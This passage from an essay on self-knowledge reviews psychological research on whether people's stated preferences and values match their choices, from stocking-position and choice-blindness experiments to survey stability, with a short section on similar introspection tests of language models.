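
Katherine's husband has one statement and a few months of behaviour as evidence. A psychologist can collect far more evidence about smaller matters by giving someone a hundred choices and then asking what guided them. Suppose a woman repeatedly chooses between two homes to rent, one larger and the other with a better kitchen. If she takes the larger home even when its kitchen is much worse, size matters more to her than the kitchen does. By varying both features, researchers can estimate a weight for each one, which shows how much it affects her choices. Then they ask her how much each feature mattered and compare her answers with their estimates.

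### Nisbett and Wilson's stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, gave psychologists their best-known reason to distrust people's explanations of their own choices. In one study, in what was presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the stockings' position. When he asked directly whether position could have influenced them, almost everyone said no.

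Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by looking for a plausible cause, not by observing what went on in their minds. The knit of a stocking is a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its place on a table. Similarly, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

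If this is right, a stranger who knows the same plausible causes should explain a person's choices about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other participants guessed, without seeing the file, what effect such facts would have.

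The researchers measured accuracy with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they are unrelated. For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, but the outsiders' guesses were slightly more accurate, at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports were inaccurate, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders again did about as well. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard for self-awareness, which requires people to describe their own thinking both accurately and better than an observer could.

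### What the stockings leave open

Nisbett and Wilson admitted several weaknesses in their experiments. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The results also couldn't show that people would still be wrong if told beforehand to watch how they were deciding.

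The direction of the position effect also seems to depend on the setting. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists experiments with pens, chairs, chewing gum and pictures in which people favoured the middle. The stockings are therefore a poor model of choice in general, though the shoppers' denials were still wrong, whatever produced the effect.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more basic criticism. It argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and introspection with reasoning about the past. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs, found little difference between them and settled on one, without knowing why she settled on that one. She also had no real difference in quality to report. Nobody would say that she valued stockings for being on the right, so her mistake was about what influenced her choice,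 not about her values. Nisbett and Wilson themselves granted that people know their own evaluations, emotions and plans better than observers do.

The study of the job applicant has a different problem. Each woman read only one version of the file, so the researchers could calculate the effect of the spilled coffee on the group but not on any individual. Suppose the spill made half the women like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and every woman knew how it had affected her. The average effect would be zero, and an outsider who guessed "no effect" would match it without knowing how the spill had affected any one woman. To find out whether people know what influences their judgements, researchers need many judgements from each person.

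Some researchers had collected such judgements from clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. A 1971 review found serious discrepancies between the weights these experts reported and the weights inferred from their judgements, though almost every study also found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson attributed the agreement to training. A stockbroker has learned how much a company's earnings should count, and could have recited the rule before seeing any stocks. They suggested asking people about a colleague's weights as well as their own to rule out this explanation.

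The paper became famous, but few people built on it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues, who also study choice blindness, remarked in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that no experimental research programme was continuing the earlier paper's work.

### A hundred choices between homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, returned to the question with a national sample of Americans and better statistical models. Across five studies, 723 participants made choices and 421 observed someone else's. In the three studies of choosers, each person made 100 choices between two options described in a table of nine features. Two of these studies used imaginary rental homes, and the third used real films. The film choices had a small consequence, because at the end people had to watch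 the trailer of a film they had chosen.

The researchers made everyone wait seven seconds before each choice and told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would be asked about it later. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each feature, ticked the ones that had mattered, and picked the one that had mattered most.

The participants also described how they had turned these concerns into a choice. A careful chooser might give every feature its own weight, multiply that by how well each home does on the feature, and add up the results. Many people simplify. They may go by a single feature, or treat every feature they care about as equally important. They may also notice only which home is better on a feature, and not by how much. Combining these options gives six possible methods. According to Morris and colleagues, earlier researchers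 went wrong by assuming that everybody uses the careful method. In their own study, only about 40% of participants did. Someone who counts the features on which each home is better could describe this truthfully and still look mistaken to a researcher who assumes he uses the careful method.

To see how the scoring works, take an imaginary participant, Nina, and only five features. All the numbers are made up.

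| Feature | Weight fitted to her choices | Weight she reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Kitchen | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Quiet street | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Garden | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| View | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Nina overstates how much she cares about kitchens and understates how much she cares about size, but she is roughly right about the rest. To calculate her correlation, we first subtract each column's average, 0.4 in both cases, from the weights in that column. Size, for example, becomes 0.4 in her choices and 0.2 in her report. We then multiply each pair and add the products, which gives 0.20. Finally, we divide by √(0.24 × 0.40), or about 0.31, which reflects how widely each column is spread. Her correlation is about 0.65.

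The correlation measures only whether Nina gets the pattern right, so she would have scored a perfect 1 even if she had reported exactly half of every fitted weight. The researchers therefore also calculated the average difference between the columns, which is 0.16 for Nina's answers in the table.

The real participants did well. Their correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. The average differences were 0.13, 0.12 and 0.21, on a scale from −1 to 1. Participants were less good at describing their method. In the home studies, 35% and 36% identified all of it correctly, and in the film study 47% did, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

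Part of this success came from people who had used only one feature, which is easy to report accurately. Nina, for example, would have scored 1 if she had chosen by size alone and said so. Such people made up around half of the participants in the home studies and 15% in the film study, but without them the averages fell only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. To check whether people were getting credit merely for knowing what they had ignored, the researchers also counted only each person's three most important features. The averages were then 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42. So people who weighed several features usually knew roughly how much each had counted, though distinctly less well for films.

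Individual accuracy varied widely around these averages, from almost perfect to worse than chance. The researchers could not reliably predict who would be accurate from reasoning ability, experience with renting or films, or questionnaires about self-reflection. Someone's belief that she understands herself well is therefore a poor reason to trust her account of a particular set of choices.

### Did they know better than an observer?

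High accuracy alone does not meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard. Most people prefer a quiet street to a noisy one, so an outsider could guess some of Nina's weights without meeting her. Morris and colleagues therefore paired each observer with one person from the first home study or the film study. The observer saw all 100 of that person's choices, clicked on the same options and then reported the person's weights and method. Observers, unlike the choosers, earned more for more accurate answers.

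The choosers were still more accurate than the observers. Observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with the choosers' 0.80 and 0.57. Choosers were also between 24% and 35% more likely to name the correct method. This is a much harder test than the one in the job applicant study, where outsiders had only a short description, because these observers had seen every choice and had a reason to concentrate.

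This result does not prove that people learned their weights by introspection. They may have remembered earlier flat-hunting or relied on theories about themselves, such as "I'm the sort of person who hates small rooms". Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of renting or films were no more accurate, and observers of a similar age and background to the chooser did no better.

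Nisbett and Wilson could accept much of this. They allowed that people's reports about themselves are sometimes more accurate than observers' guesses, because people remember what they were paying attention to or what they intended. If Nina decided on the tenth choice to go for size and remembers deciding it, she has remembered an intention without observing the mental process that produced her choice. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what Nina cares about in a home, because her report is better than an informed outsider's guess on either account.

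Specialists did not expect people to do this well. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 between reported and fitted weights, about half the true figure. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by only three of them. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average of 0.32. The group's prediction about methods was almost exactly right, at 36%. So the specialists underestimated how well people know what they are looking for in a home, but they were not pessimistic about self-knowledge in general.

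### From kitchens to lifelong values

The experiment made self-knowledge easier. Each feature had its own row in a table, so nobody had to work out which features were relevant. People answered minutes after choosing, and they had been paying attention to how they chose. Morris and colleagues warn that people may find it harder to notice a feature's influence when no table lists it, and that they may weigh features differently when looking for a real home.

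Their participants also had little reason to deceive themselves, since there is nothing shameful about caring more about size than about kitchens. Ralph, the professor who believes in equality but is surprised when a woman writes an excellent essay, would be a harder case. If he chose between job candidates using a table that included their sex, he might not want to notice how much weight he gave it, or to admit it if he did. Morris and colleagues expect both problems in choices about other people.

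People also don't usually value a feature of a home for its own sake. Nina may know that she gave size a weight of 0.8 without knowing whether she wants room for children or wants to impress her friends. Her choices can't show which, just as the father's long hours couldn't show why he worked them. His claim to put family above work is even less like what the experiment measured, and researchers can test a claim like that better by surveying people about their broad values and then following their later behaviour.

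Morris and colleagues have therefore refuted the sweeping sceptical claim that people are generally ignorant of what guides their choices. But the accuracy of Nina's report about kitchens is weak evidence of how accurately she would report her deepest values.

### Parents choosing schools

What people say matches what they choose less closely when the choice sounds more important. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, asked people to imagine choosing a high school for their children. In each of 14 choices, participants picked one of three schools that differed in seven features, such as graduation rate and average test score. They then rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 9 and said what percentage of their decisions had depended on it.

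Across four studies, the average correlation between these answers and the fitted weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. The researchers compare this with the 0.40 to 0.70 typical of studies in other fields that measure people's weights in two different ways. Parents of teenagers did no better than a general sample. In one study, some participants also saw a grade for each school from an invented ratings website. When choosing, they gave the grade between 12% and 17% of the total weight, depending on the version, but they reported giving it only 6% to 12%.

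Some of the disagreement is measurement error, because 14 choices can't reveal anyone's weights precisely. To estimate how much, Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights. Even these simulated people scored only between 0.69 and 0.79 on average. The real participants' score of about 0.5 should therefore be compared with roughly 0.75 rather than 1, and it is still well below that.

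These scores also measure something different from Nina's. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person knew which features mattered most to her. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one feature at a time, testing whether those who said they gave it more weight than other people did were right. Parents who correctly say that graduation rates matter more to them than the share of pupils in advanced courses will do well on the first measure. But they may not know whether they care about graduation rates more than other parents do, in which case they will do badly on the second. A friend helping one family choose a school needs the first kind of knowledge, while an official who wants to find out which families care most about graduation rates needs the second, which was weaker in these studies.

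Cash and Oppenheimer also calculated that the stated weights and the fitted weights would have led to different schools in between 16% and 21% of the choices. They take this as a warning to governments that let parents choose schools, since parents who don't know their own priorities may pick the wrong one. But, as with the father who came home late, the mismatch doesn't show whether a parent failed to live up to his values or misdescribed them, in which case he may have picked the right school.

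The two questions participants answered differ in the same way. The first, what percentage of their decisions depended on test scores, is about their conduct, so their choices can show that the answer is wrong. Asking how important test scores are to them is closer to asking for a value report. A mother may sincerely rate test scores as unimportant and still keep choosing the schools with the highest scores, and her choices alone don't prove her rating wrong.

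### The same test on language models

Researchers can also put these questions to AI language models, which they can train to choose using preferences where they have set how heavily each feature should count. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented random preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and trained two OpenAI models on examples of the characters' choices without stating the weights. When they later asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature, the answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights in the models' own choices. Untrained versions scored close to zero, so common sense could not explain the result. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, even for characters not covered by those examples. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, and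 *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that the training may have stored a fact about each preference, which the models retrieve without monitoring how they decide. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that one of their models learned to choose by the intended weights before it could report its own weights accurately. Partway through training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. With further training on choices alone, the figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

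Models without this training often describe themselves less accurately. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked eight versions of fairly small models to choose between drugs, policies or pieces of software and to name the feature that mattered most. Weights fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, but the models named the feature that best explained their choice only 61% of the time. Other studies compare the values models state in general with what they do in particular cases. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports substantial gaps in six models, based on a collection of 14,784 actions. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports that when models write dialogue, it departs from their stated values even if they reason explicitly first. However, choosing an action on paper has no consequences for the model, so these gaps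 may be between two kinds of statement. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) raises this objection to most earlier work and describes a stricter test, in which twenty models had to carry out the tasks they chose.

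## Experiments that alter the question or swap the answer

Morris and colleagues recorded people's choices and reports without interfering. Other researchers interfere by asking for the same preference in two different ways, or by secretly replacing a person's answer to see whether he objects.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of gambles like this one.

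| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

In their first experiment, 173 students said which gamble in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each gamble and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask more for that ticket. Yet 127 of the students asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Their prices averaged 7 cents below the average result for safe bets and $3.56 above it for long shots. A student who followed those averages would ask $3.88 for the safe bet in the table and $7.50 for the long shot.

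The students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the reverse in only 3.1%. Careless slips alone can't explain this imbalance, because they would produce mismatches in both directions.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price a gamble by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards. The safe bet needs hardly any adjustment from $4, because it nearly always pays. The long shot needs a large adjustment from $16, but people don't adjust enough. When they choose between two gambles, they have no such starting point and focus more on the odds. One student defended a price by pointing out that it was less than half the prize. When the interviewer reminded him that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he admitted he hadn't been thinking about the odds.

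That student took part in a stricter version of the experiment, in which 14 people played for real money on a roulette wheel. They made every choice and named every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and only the last answer counted. Eleven of them still reversed at least once. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550. He said he was satisfied with his answers. At his final prices, a dealer could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer with no bet to play.

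The researchers interviewed eleven participants who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about a money pump like this one, and two refused. Those who changed may have recognised a mistake by their own standards. But the interviewer pushed harder the longer a participant resisted, so some may have just given in.

Economists' theories assume that one ranking lies behind both answers, so they had good reason to hope that the effect would disappear under better conditions. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) openly set out to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They varied the incentives and the procedure, and considered whether students had behaved oddly because psychologists have a reputation for deceiving people. The reversals persisted. Collins and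 James (2015) note that Cox and Grether later made them less common, and that in some experiments with repetition and feedback the remaining reversals went about equally in both directions. Practice can therefore remove much of the pattern, but people rarely get to practise the decisions that matter most to them.

### Preferences made while answering

Paul Slovic came to think that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, and that how they are asked affects the result. The psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated this with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. On Slovic's view, a person pricing an unfamiliar gamble is often like the third umpire, because they had no price in mind until they were asked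 for one.

Later models describe one way this could happen. A person may care about both the odds and the prize but weigh them differently in different tasks. Suppose we score each gamble out of 100 for its chance of winning and for its prize, with the larger prize counting as 100. The safe bet scores 99 and 25, and the long shot scores 33 and 100. The totals below use invented weights and ignore the small losses.

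| Task | Weight on odds | Weight on prize | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 0.7 | 0.3 | 76.8 | 53.1 |
| Pricing | 0.4 | 0.6 | 54.6 | 73.2 |

The same person prefers the safe bet in one task and the long shot in the other, without making an arithmetic mistake. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found earlier that ratings of attractiveness, like choices, depend mainly on the odds, so people may rate the safe bet as more attractive and still ask a higher price for the long shot. Eye-tracking research supports the idea that people weight the odds and the amounts differently in different tasks, because the task affects how much they look at each. A rival theory is that people switch to a different rule for combining the two. Collins and James attribute the reversals partly to the type of answer required and partly to randomness in people's choices.

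If weights depend on the task, Nina's weight of 0.8 for size describes how she chooses between homes, and she might weigh size differently when deciding how much rent to offer. Her report can accurately describe her choices even if no single fixed ranking guides everything she does. But the gamblers already wanted money and liked good odds before the experiment. They seem to have lacked only a settled view of how much of one to give up for the other.

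### Swapped faces

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University in Sweden changed people's answers instead of the question. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter held up two cards, each with a second card hidden behind it. After the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the cards down and, on some trials, slid across the hidden card, which showed the face that the participant had rejected. The participant picked it up and explained the choice.

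Each person saw 15 pairs of faces, and in three of them the experimenter swapped the chosen face for the other. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Including swaps they reported only in interviews afterwards raises the figure to at most 26%. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike. Johansson and colleagues call this failure "choice blindness".

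Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. Some participants gave reasons that applied only to the photograph they were holding, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups of shoppers, but here the researchers could show that a particular person's stated reason could not have been the real one. Other participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn, so some trace of the original choice could survive the swap.

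*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) reports similar results with jam and tea. People tasted or smelled two varieties, chose one, and then sampled the other, which the researchers had secretly swapped in. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. Researchers have since tried swaps on annotators, who compare AI outputs to produce training data.

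### Swapped moral opinions

Because few people have much at stake in choosing between strangers' faces or jams, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the method on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to complete a survey, rating 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the others rated statements on issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

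The survey covered two pages on a clipboard. On the first page, the researchers had lightly glued a slip with the original statements over a printed set in which some statements were reversed. After rating the statements, the participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard to fill in the second page, and a patch of stronger glue on the back held on to the slip. When the participant turned back to the first page, the slip stayed behind, leaving the same ratings beside the altered statements. A person who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted to do so.

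The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of which now meant the opposite of what they had intended. He also summed up each position, for example by asking, "so you do agree that...?" Participants corrected 47% of the reversed answers, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. When they corrected an answer, they usually assumed that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal.

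Many then defended their new position. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original ratings. They judged unanimously that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants also tended to argue more forcefully when the false rating was extreme, such as a 9, than when it was close to the middle.

Hall and colleagues left out neutral answers, which mean the same after a reversal. The accepted reversals were large, averaging 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. This makes it hard to say that participants were simply undecided, unless many gave strong answers to questions on which they had no strong view.

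### Noticing without objecting

Someone who doesn't object to a swap may still have noticed it. He may think he pressed the wrong button, or may not want to tell a researcher that she has made a mistake. Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy by promising not to judge anyone's opinions. They also argued that people's surprise at learning of the trick would be hard to fake.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested whether people notice swaps without saying so by measuring their pupils, which widen when something surprises them. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which later showed them the rejected picture in 8 of the 30 trials. They reported 56% of these swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants looked at all the pairs again and identified 84% of the swapped ones. Their pupils had also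 widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned. Ten participants never objected during the task, and nine of these said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant at first exclaimed that they hadn't chosen the picture, then gave reasons for choosing it.

This is strong evidence that people can notice a swap without saying so, at least with distinctive pictures on a screen. The evidence is weaker for faces. In a second experiment with 23 people and black-and-white portraits, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported at the time. Their pupils widened even at swaps they never identified. They may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten which ones they were, or their pupils may have reacted to a mismatch they weren't aware of. Pupil size can't distinguish between these explanations. Picking out a pair afterwards also doesn't prove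 that someone noticed the swap at the time, because they may remember which picture they had to explain and now see that they prefer the other.

Trust in the experimenter also affects whether people report a swap. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues interrupted a computerised version of the face experiment with a fake error message. An actor then came in to fix the problem, behaving either confidently or as if he didn't know what he was doing. On the next swap, 44% of those who had met the incompetent actor reported the change, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one. By the swap after that, the difference had shrunk and was no longer statistically reliable. Two further experiments found a similar short-lived effect when people heard or read beforehand that the researchers were inexperienced or unreliable.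 Most people can sensibly assume that a laboratory will hand back the right photograph, so accepting the wrong one may reflect that assumption more than how well they know their own taste.

People also notice more swaps when someone helps them recall how they chose. Marchant and colleagues cite an experiment by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues in which participants detected 80% of swaps with a guided interview, compared with 33% without one. So people often still had information about their original choice, even if they didn't use it when the experimenter simply asked for their reasons.

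### When the false answer lasts

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, asked people to choose between the same faces again after a swap. People became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected but now believed they had chosen, and they rated it more highly than before. Politeness alone doesn't explain this, because people who had merely kept quiet about the swap should have gone back to their original preferences once the pressure was off.

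During Sweden's 2010 general election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried to move voters between the left and right coalitions. Participants stated how they intended to vote and gave their views on 12 issues that divided the coalitions. The experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side and stuck it over the first. Participants explained some of the altered answers, correcting 22% of those they discussed. The experimenter then added up the results with them, and 92% accepted a total that put them on the opposite side.

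When participants stated their voting intention again, they had moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false result on a 100-millimetre line. A comparison group, whose answers the researchers left alone, moved 1.7 millimetres. The paper's headline figure of 48% willing to consider changing coalition includes people who were undecided at the start. Only 29% began with a preference and ended up undecided or on the other side. That is still a large effect for a short conversation, though nobody checked how these people voted.

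Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, altered people's answers to political questions and asked for the same opinions again a week later. People who had accepted a false answer still held views closer to it than their original ones, and the change was larger among those who had also given arguments for it. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made both Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least briefly.

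These results are hard to explain by politeness alone, but a conscious change of mind could explain them. A voter may notice the altered answer, decide on reflection that it is defensible, and keep it. That wouldn't be choice blindness, though the false answer would still have changed his opinion. A week is also too short to tell whether he would keep his new view among friends who disagree with it.

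### Listing reasons

Arguing for a false answer made the change larger, but thinking up reasons can also distort a judgement that nobody has tampered with. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The students' ratings correlated with the experts' rankings at 0.11 among those who had analysed their reasons and 0.55 among those who hadn't.

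Wilson and Schooler thought that people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may not be the reasons they like a jam. A student might write that a jam is lumpy, conclude that she must dislike it, and lower her rating. The woman in Lawlor's example may have done the same with a larger decision. She talks herself into wanting to live in the country, then looks only at flats in the city.

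A student who disagrees with the experts may still be right about what he likes. In 1993, Wilson and several colleagues addressed this objection by letting students choose a poster to take home. Those who had first listed their reasons were, on average, less satisfied with their posters a few weeks later. The study compares the students' choices with their own later feelings, so it is better evidence that listing reasons can mislead people about what they will like.

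The result does not extend easily to moral values. A taste in posters can be sound even if the person can't defend it. But on Watson's account, a person's values are what she would calmly defend as part of a good life, so someone who drops a principle after finding no good reason for it may now be reporting her values more accurately. Wilson also found that explaining an attitude disrupts it most in people who know little about the subject. A woman who has thought about privacy for years already has her reasons and is less likely to be misled by having to state them.

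### Strong views, and values held before the question

Other evidence also suggests that these manipulations work less well on things people know or care about. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reviews a study in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate. In another, people noticed almost all the false answers they were given about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. In the Swedish moral survey, participants were more likely to correct a reversal if their original rating was more extreme. Politically active people were also more likely to notice reversals on current issues than on general principles. About half of the voters whose intentions didn't change said this was because they were loyal to an ideology or had always voted that way.

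Even when their ratings were most extreme, participants in the moral survey missed almost a third of the reversals. Those who said that they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else, and neither did voters who described themselves as certain or engaged. Most people also overestimate their ability to notice such swaps. When the Lund researchers asked participants whether they would notice, between 80% and 90% said that they would. A person's claim to feel strongly is therefore a poor test of how firmly she holds a particular opinion.

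Accepting a reversal is weak evidence that a person's original answer was a non-attitude, the term researchers use for an answer from someone with no opinion. A survey page with his own marks on it is good evidence of what he said a few minutes earlier, and he may reasonably trust it more than his memory, just as a shopper may trust a receipt. Deferring to the page shows only that he didn't hold his answer firmly enough to overrule it. Hall and colleagues were also reluctant to conclude that people who accepted a reversal had no opinion, because it would mean that about half of Swedes had no real views on the most prominent moral issues of the day, but their reluctance isn't evidence against that conclusion.

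An opinion about surveillance usually depends on final values rather than being one itself. A woman may care about privacy and safety for their own sakes but have only a rough idea of how to weigh them when they conflict. If the experimenter alters her survey to show that she supports monitoring e-mail, she can defend that answer by appealing to safety, and if it shows that she opposes it, by appealing to privacy. The experimenter has changed her verdict on a policy, but she may have held both underlying values for years.

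The swap experiments began with the survey, so they could not show whether a participant already valued privacy. Researchers would need evidence from before the survey. If she had given money to a privacy charity every month for ten years, she would already have valued privacy, even if she then read out the reversed statement and argued for it.

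## Surveys and field studies of stated values and later conduct

If someone has donated to a privacy charity for ten years, an experimenter cannot swap that record for a different one. Most people leave no record that clear, so researchers have to ask the same people again after months or years to see whether their stated values last. They also compare the answers with what people do, pay or read to see whether the values predict conduct.

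### Opinions that change between interviews

Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) discusses interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years over a four-year period. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse estimated from votes in Congress that about 18 congressmen in 20 would have given the same answer twice.

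The figure of 13 would result if 6 people in 20 had a firm opinion and the other 14 guessed. Half of the guessers, 7 people, would pick the same side twice by luck, and adding the 6 with firm opinions gives 13. Converse thought something like this was happening, and called the guessers' answers non-attitudes.

Converse's best evidence was that people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If opinions had drifted gradually, the second answers should have predicted the third better. He then tested a model in which some people held fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. It fitted almost perfectly on the question he thought most remote from people's lives, whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electrical power. It fitted other questions less well, and he supposed that a small group of people had really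 changed their minds on those.

But the inconsistency Converse found would also appear if everybody had fixed opinions and the questions were vague. A man who wants cheap public housing but private power companies might answer a question covering both with housing in mind one year and electricity the next. His answers would change at random while his opinions stayed the same. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) estimated how much inconsistency vague questions could produce and concluded that they accounted for nearly all of what Converse had found.

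Converse had already considered this reply. He found that people who had brought up an issue themselves during the interviews gave much more stable answers on it. Since the wording was the same for everyone, he argued that the wording could not be the whole problem.

### What averaging can and cannot show

If people's survey answers change over time because the questions are vague, averaging their answers to several questions on the same subject should help, since the errors will partly cancel. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) did this in *The Strength of Issues* and found that people's opinions on broad subjects, such as economic policy, were much more stable than single answers suggested.

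Suppose, as a made-up example, that people's views on economic policy never change, and that the variance of those views (how widely they differ from person to person) is 4. Each answer also contains a random error with a variance of 6. The errors in one interview are unrelated to those in the next, so the two sets of answers correlate only because of the underlying views. The correlation between interviews is therefore the views' share of the total variance, which for a single question is 4 ÷ (4 + 6), or 0.40. Averaging four questions leaves the variance of the views at 4 but cuts the variance of the error to 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5.

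| Questions averaged | Variance of views | Variance of error | Correlation between interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.87 |

Nobody in the example changes her mind, yet a researcher who asked only one question might conclude that few people had real opinions.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that people hold conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer survey questions from whichever thoughts come to mind. Averaging answers would smooth out this variation within the person as it does variation caused by question wording, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the source of the error.

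Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (2019), examined whose answers become stable over time when several questions are averaged. They used interviews with 475 Americans from 1972 and 1976 that included four questions on economic policy. Averaging all four questions, instead of using one, raised the average correlation between the two years' answers from 0.43 to 0.61. The researchers also divided people by whether they knew which presidential candidate stood to the left of the other on each issue. After averaging, the correlation was 0.88 among those who knew this on all four issues and 0.36 among those who knew it on none. Surveys from other years and from Britain showed a similar difference, and the researchers estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

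A low correlation can also arise because people in a group hold similar views. If the variance of views in the example were 1 instead of 4, the correlation for four questions would fall from 0.73 to 0.40, even though nobody had become less consistent. Freeder and colleagues report similar results with other measures of stability, so similarity of views probably doesn't account for the difference. Their finding supports Converse's view of people who don't follow an issue and his critics' view of people who do.

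Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, looked for a link between the stability of people's opinions and their deeper values in two panels with more than 22,000 people and found no compelling evidence of one. Some people may instead have learned their party's position and repeated it, so a man who gives the same answer about taxes for ten years may be showing loyalty to his party rather than a settled view about fairness.

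### Changing an answer within minutes

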